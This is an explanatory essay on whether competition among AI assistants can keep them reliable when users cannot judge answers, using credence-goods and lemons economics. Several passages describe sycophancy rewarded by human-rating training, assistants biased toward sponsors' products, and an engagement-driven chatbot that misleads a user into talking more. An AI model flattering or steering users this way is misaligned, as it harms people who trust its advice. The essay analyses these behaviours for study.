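# Can consumer choice among AI assistants discipline quality when users cannot judge competence?

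## What it takes for customers' choices to improve a product

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people choose and use directly. Several companies offer assistants, usually with a free version, and people use them for facts, drafts, code, pictures and advice. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026. Roughly one in twelve of them paid, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

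In many trades, customers' choices keep quality up without anyone planning it. A bakery that sells stale bread loses customers to the bakery across the road because people can taste that the bread is stale. Users of AI assistants often find quality harder to judge, since they ask because they do not know the answer. It is therefore unclear whether competition rewards reliable and honest assistants or mainly agreeable ones. Economists have studied the same problem in medicine, car repair and schooling for about fifty years, and most of the useful concepts come from that work.

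### Search, experience and credence goods

Suppose a user asks an assistant in one evening for a vegetarian restaurant near the station, a spreadsheet formula that totals her expenses by month, and advice on whether to see a doctor about a four-day headache.

She can check the restaurant suggestion before she sets out by looking up the menu, the address, the opening hours and whether the place is still open. The suggestion, though not the meal, is what economists call a search good, a product the buyer can judge by inspection before buying. The formula is an experience good, a product whose quality the buyer learns by using it. She pastes it in and sees whether the totals match her receipts. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. The economist Phillip Nelson introduced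 the distinction in 1970.

Advice about the headache is a third kind of product, a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. If the assistant tells her to rest and drink water, and the headache goes away, the advice may have been sound or she may have been lucky. She cannot tell which from her recovery. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

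A buyer of a credence good can still judge some of what they bought. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a car owner can see whether the car runs after a repair, but not whether a smaller repair would have been enough. The paper distinguishes undertreatment (too little to fix the problem), overtreatment (more than the problem needed) and overcharging (a bill for work the seller never did). The first two have close counterparts in the headache case, where an assistant can reassure someone who needed a doctor or send someone with a tension headache to the emergency room. The patient is less able to judge the result than the car owner, because many symptoms clear up untreated and some serious ones take months to show.

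Some evidence supports this worry. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, though needless surgery may not explain all of it, because doctors may differ from other people in health and habits.

AI assistants fit this literature imperfectly. In the standard story, the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car and lies about it for money. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the 1973 argument as depending on two conditions: the customer lacks the expertise to assess what is needed, and it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller. An assistant that answers a question about a headache usually has no treatment to sell.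 Its typical fault is being wrong, and possibly nobody at the company knows about the error. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention sellers who differ in their ability to diagnose, which is the central case for assistants, but deliberately leave them out of their model.

The first ingredient is fully present, though. When people use a language model as their main source of expert knowledge, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) treats the model as an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. A second opinion is easy to get, since the user can put the same question to another assistant. If the two disagree, however, she still needs some way to decide between them.

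OpenAI's classification of a million consumer requests a month gives only a rough idea of how many involve credence goods, because it sorts requests by topic and not by how easily a user could check the answer. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions, was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1% of requests. Help with programming, maths and data analysis, where a user can often test the result, had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6% in a little over two years. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to HLTH's *40M Users Turn to ChatGPT Daily for Health Questions, OpenAI Reports* (2026), though that figure includes questions about insurance and bills.

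Since one product answers all these requests, the user may judge it by its answers about the restaurant and the formula, and then trust its answer about the headache. The first two answers are some evidence about the third, but only weak evidence. The same underlying model produces all of them, and a model that handles formulas badly is unlikely to diagnose well. But a company that knows which answers users check has a reason to put its effort there, and a working formula is little evidence that the assistant will admit ignorance when it has no good answer.

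### Three conditions, and how each can fail

For choice to discipline quality, three things have to hold:

- Buyers perceive the difference between a better product and a worse one.
- They act on it, by switching, paying, leaving or telling others.
- Sellers gain by improving, or lose custom by not improving.

The first can fail when, as in the headache example, a user gets bad advice but recovers anyway and never notices the fault. The second fails when people notice a fault but stay, out of habit or because they assume the alternatives are no better. The third can fail even when users leave. If most of them weren't paying, the company loses little subscription income, though it may still want them as future subscribers or as an audience for advertising. The third can also fail if a cheaper change, such as a friendlier tone, attracts as many customers as real improvement would.

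*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) offers early evidence on the first steps in this process. It surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. Of 170 active users with complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more assistants in the past six months, and the average was 2.83. Users also notice some errors, since hallucination (confident statements that are false) was one of their two most common frustrations. Yet satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was statistically indistinguishable. Perhaps the three were about equally good for what these users wanted, or perhaps the users could not see the differences; satisfaction scores alone cannot show which. Habit also seems to matter. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. The sample came largely from technology forums and professional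 networks, and nearly 80% used an assistant daily, so the general public probably tries fewer assistants.

### Which quality?

So far, "quality" has covered several things, and an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. Competence is how often the assistant gets things right. Honesty about uncertainty is whether its expressed confidence matches its accuracy. Most of the answers it calls "probably" true should be true, and it should say when it is guessing. Agreeableness is how pleasant and supportive it is to deal with. Its ability to hold attention is how long people stay and how often they return.

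Users perceive these to very different degrees. They notice agreeableness within a sentence or two. The company can measure attention down to the second, whether or not the user thinks about it. Users can judge competence on the formula but mostly can't on the headache. Honesty about uncertainty may be the hardest to see, because a single answer hardly reveals it. A user would need to remember many answers and how confident each one was, then learn which were right. Worse, an honest "I'm not sure" can look like incompetence next to a rival's confident guess.

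A patient explanation in a kind tone is worth having, and people may learn more from it, so agreeableness is not in itself a defect. It becomes a problem when it displaces the other qualities. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Experiments have since measured how much people prefer it.

### Training on human ratings

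Customers' choices are not the only route by which human preferences shape an assistant. Companies first train a model to predict text, and then adjust it using judgements of its answers. In the common method, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such picks the company fits a second program, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. It chooses the scores so that the gap between them predicts the picks:

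P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. Further training then pushes the assistant towards answers that score highly.

The formula has no term for truth. Truth affects the score only if raters reward it, and they can reward only what they notice. Suppose one answer about the headache is correct but dry, and the other is warm but contains an error. In this example, with invented numbers, one rater in five spots the error and picks the correct answer, while the rest pick the warm answer 70% of the time. The warm answer then wins 56% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. If the other raters' preferences stayed the same, about 29% of raters would have to catch the error for the two answers to tie.

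Companies know about this and have partial remedies. They hire doctors and programmers as raters, use other AI models to check answers against written principles, and train on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code that must pass a test. Computer marking works best for tasks like the spreadsheet formula, which the user could have checked anyway. Where these remedies fall short, customers will often miss the same errors that raters missed in training, so the market cannot be relied on to correct them.

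### Disclosure, minimum standards and liability

Other trades have rules to help poorly informed customers. Disclosure rules and schemes publish information about quality, such as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, and leave the choice to buyers. Disclosure helps meet the first condition and relies on the other two. Some experimental evidence supports it for experience goods. *Product Testing in Markets for Experience Goods* (Spitzer, Huck and Tyran, 2026) found that cheap test signals made an experimental market more efficient, though by less than theory predicted. Expensive signals also helped, which theory had not predicted.

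A minimum standard bars products or sellers below a set quality. Where the law lets only licensed electricians wire a house, whoever grants the licence must be able to recognise bad wiring, but the householder need not. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defective or inadequate product or service. For example, a garage that botches a brake repair must pay for the resulting crash. Liability acts on the third condition by making poor quality expensive for the seller. It depends on someone tracing the harm back to its cause, which is easier with brakes than with advice. Economists who study credence goods often define liability more strictly. In the work of Dulleck and colleagues, a liable seller has to provide a treatment sufficient to solve the customer's problem, so undertreatment cannot occur. Courts rarely enforce liability that completely. Formal models of hidden quality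 show when each of these rules helps and when it backfires.

### Schools as a comparison

AI assistants have been mass products only since late 2022, so there is no long record of how choice affects them. There is one for school choice, and schools share two awkward features with assistants.

A customer's results depend partly on the seller and partly on the customer. A school with excellent exam results may teach well or may enrol children who would have done well anywhere. Researchers therefore distinguish what a school adds to its pupils' results (its effectiveness, or value added) from the part that comes from the pupils it enrols (peer quality). Harris (2023), in *How Free Market Logic Fails in Schooling*, argues that parents who go by raw pass rates misjudge schools, and that markets do not make the statistical adjustment for them. Assistants raise a similar problem. A skilled programmer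 gets good code out of a mediocre assistant because she asks precisely and fixes its mistakes, and a healthy person's headache goes away whatever the assistant advised.

The second is delay. Harris notes that the parents of a child starting kindergarten would wait 13 years to observe any adult outcome, by which time most of the teachers will have moved on. Advice about a pension or a persistent symptom can take years to prove good or bad, and by then the model that gave it will be gone, because companies replace their models far more often than schools replace their staff.

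Harris argues against school vouchers and free-market schooling, and he holds that schools violate every condition for an efficient market to an unusual extent. Several of those violations have no close parallel among AI assistants. Few families live near many schools, and a school needs at least a few hundred pupils to be viable, so families have few options and good schools fill up. An AI company has no catchment area and can serve another user at low cost. Pupils also affect one another's learning, which gives schools a reason to compete for able children instead of teaching better. But the answer a user gets from an assistant hardly depends on who else uses it, and the company has little reason to turn anyone away.

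Switching assistants is also easier than switching schools. A child who changes school leaves friends and teachers behind. People who changed assistants used to lose the preferences and context stored in the old one, but Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools that carry these over to Gemini, and Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* describes a similar transfer to Claude. Moving a full chat history can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Many assistants are also free to try.

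These differences affect which evidence from schools applies to assistants. If good schools fail to grow because they have no free places, we can infer little about assistants from that. But parents with real alternatives may choose a school by the pupils it enrols and overlook how well it teaches. Free trials and easy switching would not stop users of assistants from overlooking quality in the same way.

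## Economic models of hidden quality, minimum standards and disclosure

If buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one, they will not pay extra for the good one. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that this can push good products off the market. His main example was the used car, because the owner knows its faults and the buyer does not ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

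### How unreliable assistants could drive out reliable ones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies sell two kinds of assistant by monthly subscription. A reliable assistant is worth $20 a month to a buyer and costs $12 to supply. An unreliable one is worth $4 and costs $2. Both are worth supplying because buyers value each at more than it costs to supply.

Buyers cannot tell reliable assistants from unreliable ones, but they know how common each kind is. If half the assistants are reliable, one picked at random is worth $12 on average, so buyers will pay $12 and reliable sellers just cover their costs. If only 40% are reliable, the average falls to 0.4 × $20 + 0.6 × $4 = $10.40. Reliable sellers then lose $1.60 on each subscription and leave the market. Buyers realise that only unreliable assistants remain, and pay at most $4. They expect a poor product and get one, so nobody is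 deceived. The loss is the $8 a month that buyer and seller could have shared on each reliable subscription that is no longer sold.

Akerlof's own example is more extreme. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them want to sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it destroys as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

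The sellers in Akerlof's car market are anonymous, so someone who sells a good car raises the average quality for everybody and gets almost none of the benefit. AI companies differ because users know whether an answer came from ChatGPT or Gemini. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies because a disappointed customer can retaliate by buying less from the brand in future.

The costs also differ, because a company pays for much of an assistant's reliability before launch, in training and testing. Once that money is spent, a disappointing price will not make the company withdraw a good model, but it may lead the company to spend less on checking the next one. If the lemons problem affects assistants, it would probably appear as companies gradually putting less effort into qualities that users cannot see, rather than as good companies suddenly leaving the market.

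### Reputation and the chance of discovery

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined whether a brand name alone can keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, that firms care only about money, and that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer hears about it and never returns.

Even that punishment fails if the price only just covers the cost of good quality. An honest firm then earns only a normal return, so it has no future profit to lose and can gain by cheating once. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality. To keep firms honest, the price has to exceed the cost of good quality by enough that future profits outweigh the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay.

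In this model, new firms cannot compete away high profits by cutting prices, as they normally would, because customers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as advertising or expensive shop fittings, and this spending serves as collateral. An AI company's trained model might also serve as collateral, since a model that nobody trusts is worth little to anyone else. Its computer chips are weaker collateral because another company could use them.

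Klein and Leffler note that the premium has to be higher when customers communicate imperfectly. For assistants, the chance that customers discover bad quality may matter more than anything else, so the model below includes it explicitly. The model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Let *p* be the price, *c*_H the cost of supplying good quality and *c*_L the cost of supplying bad quality. Let *r* be the interest rate per period, and *q* the chance per period that customers notice bad quality and all leave.

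A company that cuts quality for one period saves *c*_H − *c*_L. With probability *q* it loses its future profits from honest supply, which are worth (*p* − *c*_H)/*r* today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

q × (p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L

Rearranging gives the margin the company must earn:

p − c_H ≥ (r/q)(c_H − c_L)

The same condition applies to a company that plans to keep cheating until customers notice. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derives a premium of the same form in a fuller model, with the interest rate divided by the probability that buyers observe the true quality.

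Suppose the period is a month, the interest rate is 1% a month, and a reliable assistant costs $2 a month more to supply than an unreliable one.

| Chance of discovery per month (q) | Average wait for discovery | Margin needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | $0.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 months | $0.20 |
| 0.01 | about 8 years | $2.00 |
| 0.001 | about 83 years | $20.00 |

If users soon notice a bad answer, such as a spreadsheet formula that gives the wrong total, a margin of four cents a month is enough to deter the company from cutting quality. For advice that users almost never see fail, preventing a cut that saves $2 would take a $20 margin. A reliable assistant was worth only $20 in the earlier example, so nobody would pay that margin on top of the cost. Klein and Leffler recognised that firms do not supply extra quality when the premium exceeds what that quality is worth to buyers.

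Late discovery does less damage than no discovery. Shapiro also considered buyers who always find out about bad quality, but only after a delay. If the delay is five years, his formula gives a margin of $1.63 in this example, far more than four cents but far less than $20. The formula assumes that buyers eventually hold the company responsible. But someone who finds out after five years that an assistant gave bad pension advice may think the company's newer models have fixed the problem.

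The calculation also assumes that all customers leave once the fault is discovered. If only half leave, the required margin doubles. A published test can raise both the chance of discovery and the number of customers who act on it, even though most users never check an answer themselves.

A company earns a margin on a non-paying user only if it expects advertising or a later subscription to bring in more than it costs to serve that person. Otherwise it has no reason to protect its reputation with that user. In this model, new rivals give dissatisfied users somewhere to go, but they also reduce the margins that make a good reputation worth keeping.

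Klein and Leffler's argument also requires that a cheating firm cannot expand its sales too quickly, since a large enough one-time gain would outweigh any loss of future sales. They calculated that at an interest rate of 5%, the premium deters cheating as long as cheating does not raise output more than twentyfold. They thought this condition was easy to satisfy because most producers' costs rise steeply as they expand, but software could violate it because it is easily copied. A small AI company might conceivably grow that fast with a persuasive but unreliable product, though a company that already has a billion users could not.

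Bonroy and Constantatos (2014), in *On the Economics of Labels*, are more pessimistic about credence goods. They argue that reputation has almost no effect when buyers never learn the quality, so certification by a trusted outsider is the only reliable signal. The formula gives the same result when *q* is zero, because no margin is then large enough. Assistants fall between credence goods and goods whose quality buyers do learn, because users can check some of their answers.

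### When a minimum standard helps

A minimum standard removes the worst products, which raises the average quality buyers can expect. It also removes products that some buyers would have wanted at a low price. The subscription example shows both effects. Suppose 100 sellers can each serve one customer, with the same values and costs as before. The table gives the total monthly gains from trade (what the assistants are worth minus what they cost), regardless of who receives them.

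| Reliable sellers out of 100 | No rule | Minimum standard | Disclosure that buyers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $180 | $80 | $260 |
| 40 | $120 | $320 | $440 |
| 60 | $560 | $480 | $560 |

If 40 of 100 sellers are reliable, the standard brings them back into a market they would otherwise leave. If 60 are reliable, they would stay anyway, so the standard only removes 40 cheap subscriptions. If 10 are reliable, it brings back 10 good subscriptions but removes 90 cheap ones. Under these numbers, a standard beats no rule only when between 20% and 50% of sellers are reliable. Disclosure never does worse, as long as buyers read it, believe it and act on it.

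Hayne Leland worked out a general version in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). In his model, sellers differ in quality, and better sellers need a higher price to stay in the market because they have better alternatives, but buyers pay for average quality. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, a low standard raises total welfare because it removes the worst sellers first, while a high standard can do more harm than good by restricting supply. Leland found that standards help most when buyers care a lot about quality, when demand does not fall much as prices rise, and when extra quality costs little to provide.

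These conditions suggest a stronger case for a standard for medical answers than for one covering everything an assistant writes, because quality matters much more in advice about a drug dose than in a birthday poem. It is harder to say whether extra quality is cheap. Once trained, a better model may cost no more to run, or it may need much more computing for each answer.

Metzger re-examined Leland's model for the US Federal Trade Commission and found that the lemons problem still held, as did the conclusion that a standard may or may not help. But Leland's stronger results, including that some licensing is always desirable, failed when Metzger assumed decreasing opportunity costs for suppliers. This matters for AI because the best companies may be able to produce reliability more cheaply than weak ones, in which case a low price would not drive them out first.

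A minimum standard can also support reputation. In Shapiro's 1980 model, a firm that cheats drops to the lowest quality the law allows. Raising that minimum reduces what the firm can save by cheating, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. In the example with a $2 cost gap, a standard that raised the cost of the worst legal assistant by $1 would halve every margin in the first table. Customers who want high quality would pay less, but those who preferred the cheap product could no longer buy it.

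Shapiro's later paper *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) analyzes rules that require training. Berk and van Binsbergen report its main findings in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (2019). Licensing and certification both tend to help customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not. Licensing can raise total surplus if customers cannot observe sellers' training. If they can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off. By analogy, the case for requiring AI companies to test their models is stronger where outsiders cannot see how much testing they do.

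Leland found that a profession that sets its own minimum quality standard is likely to set it too high, because restricting supply raises its members' income.

### Why good sellers might disclose without a rule

According to one argument, sellers will publish their quality without being forced to. Suppose four assistants answer 95%, 85%, 70% and 55% of medical questions correctly, and that a company can prove its score at no cost. If all four companies stay silent, buyers assume each assistant has the average score, 76.25%, so the company with 95% gains by publishing. The average of the other three is then 70%, so the company with 85% publishes too. That leaves an average of 62.5%, so the company with 70% also publishes. The last company need not publish, because buyers can infer from its silence that it has the lowest score.

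Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, described this process as unravelling "from the top down". Sanford Grossman developed the argument in a 1981 paper on warranties and disclosure, and Berk and van Binsbergen conclude from it that there is no reason to require disclosure if skilled sellers will disclose anyway. Lecture notes from MIT describe the full disclosure principle as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. In both cases buyers assume the best sellers are average, which leads those sellers to leave Akerlof's market but to disclose their quality in this one.

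Even so, sellers often don't disclose their quality. David Dranove and Ginger Jin reviewed research on the reasons in 2010, and the simplest is cost. If proving a score costs a company as much as it would gain from ten extra percentage points, the companies with 95% and 85% still publish. The company with 70% would gain only 7.5 points by separating itself from the one with 55%, so it stays silent and buyers cannot tell the two apart.

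The argument also depends on a score that buyers can trust, because a company's own claim about a credence good is hard to check. Quality must be measured on a single agreed scale. Otherwise, an AI company can publish only the tests on which its assistant does well, and its rivals can do the same with different tests. Every company then appears to disclose, but buyers still cannot rank them.

Buyers also have to notice what a company has left out and draw the right conclusion from it. Many people who ask an assistant about a rash have probably never looked for its medical test scores, so they learn nothing from a missing score. Finally, the company has to know how good its product is, and an AI company may not know how often its assistant gives bad advice about rare diseases.

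A mandatory test would deal with some of these problems, though not with buyers who ignore the results. A weaker alternative is voluntary certification, in which an outside body sets a demanding threshold and companies choose whether to meet it. Buehler and Schuett compared certification with a minimum standard in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* (2014). In their model, two firms must make a fixed investment to provide quality, which only some customers can observe. This resembles the AI industry more closely than a market with hundreds of doctors or car dealers does.

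In Buehler and Schuett's model, a minimum standard makes the two firms' products more alike. The firms then compete harder on price, and the prospect of low profits may stop one of them from entering the market. A certificate discourages entry less because it leaves firms free to offer different levels of quality. Buehler and Schuett found that when few customers are informed, firms will comply even with an ambitious certification standard, and certification then does more for total welfare than a minimum standard. This advantage depends on customers trusting the certificate and using it to choose.

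### When removing charlatans hurts customers

The models so far mostly concern total gains, but a rule can increase the total and still leave customers with less. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that both standards and disclosure can reduce consumer surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they did pay.

Their model describes a profession whose skill is scarce. A charlatan is someone who knows they lack the skill but sells the service anyway. Each seller can serve only one customer. Customers see an imperfect signal of each seller's ability, such as an exam result, and know how likely a person with that signal is to be a charlatan.

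Suppose 100 customers would each pay $100 for competent service, and offering the service costs sellers nothing. Only 10 sellers are competent, but there are so many charlatans that sellers outnumber customers. The least promising seller anyone hires then has to work for free, because others are ready to take the job. If that seller has a 2% chance of being competent, the customer gets an expected benefit of $2 and pays nothing. A seller with a 30% chance can charge $28, since customers would choose the free seller at any higher price. Every customer therefore gains $2 on average, and total consumer surplus is $200.

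Now a public body publishes the names of all the charlatans. Only 10 sellers remain for 100 customers, and the price rises to $100, the full value of the service to a customer. Ten customers pay it and the other 90 go without, so consumer surplus falls from $200 to zero. As Berk explained in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), market prices were already lower to allow for charlatans. Publishing the names removes both that discount and competition.

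The result also holds when customers value the service differently. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated a case in which valuations are spread evenly from zero to a maximum. Even when there was one skilled seller for every five customers, consumer surplus was more than twice as high with charlatans in the market as with perfect information.

In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, a minimum standard removes many charlatans, but also some competent sellers who are unlucky in the exam. Customers lose, and so does the sector as a whole, because it supplies less skill. Disclosure raises the sector's total surplus by sorting sellers more accurately, but skilled sellers gain more than the entire increase, which leaves customers worse off. The model predicts that trade groups will prefer licences to certificates, and Berk and van Binsbergen offer this as an explanation for the spread of licensing. The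 actual losses may be distributed differently. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that workers bear 70% of the welfare loss from occupational licensing and consumers 30%.

Berk and van Binsbergen do not claim that all such rules are harmful. They treat the model as a starting point, and ask anyone who defends a rule to say which of these assumptions is wrong and whether it matters enough to reverse the result:

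- The supply of skill is fixed, at least in the short term.
- Buyers correctly allow for the risk of meeting a charlatan.
- Prices adjust to reflect that risk.

### Do those assumptions fit AI assistants?

The assumption that skill is in fixed supply fits AI companies badly because, unlike surgeons, they can take on many more customers at low cost. The example changes if three companies have a competent product and each could serve all 100 customers at a cost of $10 per customer. Once a public body identifies the three, every customer can get a competent product. Competition between them could push the price towards $10, leaving each customer with nearly $90 of surplus. The low price need not bring back Klein and Leffler's problem if the public body keeps testing and customers keep using the results, because a company that cut quality would soon lose its customers.

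The number of good companies then matters more than the number of people each can serve. If only one company is competent, disclosure gives it a monopoly and it can charge almost $100. Bonroy and Constantatos describe a milder form of this effect, in which a label divides one market into high-quality and low-quality parts with fewer sellers in each. Suppose ten equal firms share a market and three of them earn a label. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, rises from 0.10 for the whole market to 0.33 among the labelled firms. An AI company can also expand to serve more people only as far as its computing capacity allows.

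Whether buyers allow for the risk depends on what they know about assistants' mistakes. In the model, a customer who hires someone with a 30% chance of being competent knows that the chance is 30%. If the true chance were 10% but she still believed it was 30%, she would pay $28 for a service worth $10 on average, and so lose $18. Disclosure could then save her money by correcting her belief. Someone who uses a free assistant can make the same mistake by acting on its answer when they should have sought a second opinion.

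Berk and van Binsbergen accept that government action could help buyers who underestimate the risk. Van Binsbergen was more sceptical when he discussed the research with Knowledge at Wharton, asking whether governments know better than customers who the charlatans are. For AI assistants, the answer depends partly on testing. A public body can ask every assistant the same thousand medical questions, which no individual user would do. It would still have to choose questions that resemble real use and prevent companies from training their models to pass the test.

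Prices adjust much less in the market for assistants than in the model. The customer with a 2% chance of competent service was better off only because the service was free, while more promising sellers charged more. When good and bad assistants are both free, users get no discount for choosing the bad one. Disclosure would not necessarily raise the price of the good one, so users could keep the benefit of better information. Subscription prices adjust only crudely, since one monthly fee covers answers of very different reliability. Still, companies can make a free service worse instead of charging for it, for instance by showing more advertisements, tightening usage limits or reserving their best model for subscribers.

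A charlatan in the basic model provides nothing of value but does no damage, whereas bad medical advice can leave someone worse off than no advice. When Berk and van Binsbergen examined harmful charlatans separately, they found that a minimum standard still did not benefit consumers, but that disclosure could if the potential harm was large, existing signals of quality were poor, and entering the trade cost little. They doubt that this justifies certifying doctors, because medical training is so expensive that few charlatans would attempt it. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model faces a much lower barrier, so their exception may describe that part of the market better than their main result does.

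The argument about competition still applies even where the others do not. A $5 million compulsory test would cost half a cent per user for a company with a billion users and $50 per user for one with 100,000. The larger company could easily afford it, but the smaller one might never launch, even if its assistant was more reliable.

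## Models and simulations of competing AI providers

Akerlof wrote about used cars, and Klein and Leffler about branded goods. Since 2025, several groups of computer scientists and economists have modelled competing AI providers, and they disagree. Some find that competition can compensate when providers' aims differ from their users'. Others find that training AI models to win customers makes them more deceptive.

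### Providers with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user may do nearly as well with several biased assistants as with one that fully shares her aims. Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies.

In an example with two companies and invented numbers, half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 0.5 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.2. Each company cares about the patient as much as the doctor does, but also gains 0.4 whenever she prescribes its drug.

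| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Even for a patient who needs drug B, company A values its own drug at 0.6 and drug B at 0.5. Company B has the opposite bias. Yet the average of the two companies' values is always 0.2 above the doctor's, because one company or the other earns the same bonus whichever drug she prescribes.

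The general condition is that the user's aims lie approximately within the convex hull of the providers' aims, meaning the set of their weighted mixtures. Some mixture, with weights *w* that are not negative and add up to one, must match the user's values *u* to within a small error ε, after adding a constant *c*:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

This has to hold for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. In the drug example both weights are one half and ε is zero. The user does not need to know the weights.

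Suppose the doctor tries both assistants and then signs up with the more useful one. If both always recommend their own maker's drug, she gets 0.35 on average from either, so say she picks A's. Company B then also averages 0.35, because every prescription goes to its rival. If B made its assistant honest, the doctor would switch to it and B would average 0.7. Company A could not win her back with a biased assistant.

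The proof generalises this step. If the user is doing worse than she would with an honest assistant, a switch to honesty raises the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, because that average tracks hers. When the average rises, at least one provider's payoff must rise too, so some provider gains by switching. Therefore, in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The bound is 2ε because the average can be off by ε both before and after the switch.

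### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of assistants comes closer to a user's aims than any single assistant. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that asked for common-sense judgement, and treated those scores as the user's values. They treated 100 rewordings of the prompt as imperfect assistants. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single assistant. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average of the assistants did worse on films than the best single one, so the improvement there depended on how the assistants were weighted. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model did.

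These results show that errors of opinion can cancel out. They are weaker evidence about commercial aims, because rewording a prompt does not change who pays for the assistant.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough for a significant gain.

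Even without opposed commercial interests, the condition could hold if every company tried to serve the user's interests and made only random errors. But this may require many companies. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and an allowed error of 0.1, the paper's formula requires 415 independent models for 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula is conservative. But companies that train on similar text in similar ways will probably share some errors, which do not cancel out.

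### A bias that every provider shares

Now suppose that both companies gain 0.4 whenever a user keeps chatting instead of logging off. Continuing is the right choice for her 60% of the time, and the right choice is again worth 0.5 to her and the wrong one 0.2. With honest advice she would get 0.5. If both assistants always encourage her to stay, she learns nothing from them, continues every time and gets 0.38. The companies average 0.78 when she always stays and would average 0.74 if she had honest advice, so neither gains by becoming honest, and adding ten more companies with the same bias would not change this.

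The theorem still holds here, but it no longer guarantees that she avoids the wrong choice. Mixing identical aims gives the same aim, and even the best constant leaves an error of 0.2. The theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 0.4, which is more than the difference between the right choice and the wrong one.

One company with the opposite bias would restore the guarantee. A company that charges a flat monthly fee might have that bias, since every extra message adds to its computing costs. Variety in how companies earn money therefore matters more than the number of companies. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that developers chasing the same benchmark scores can still keep distinct strengths, because they differ in what they are good at producing. But two companies with different skills can both depend on advertising and therefore both want users'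 attention.

The example also relies on the model's assumption that each provider gains from what the user does even when she uses a rival's assistant. This assumption suits drug makers better than AI companies. If only the company she chose collected the bonus, the other would have a strong reason to win her over with more honest advice. Competition could then remove even a shared bias, as long as she could tell which assistant served her better.

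*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models a single emotional-support chatbot whose goal is engagement and which has no rival. The user benefits from talking when she is in a bad emotional state and is better off not talking otherwise. Suppose she is in a bad state 20% of the time and will talk only if she thinks the chance that she is in one is at least half. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell her she needs to talk every time she is in a bad state and a quarter of the time when she isn't. She then talks 40% of the time, whereas without the chatbot's advice she would never talk.

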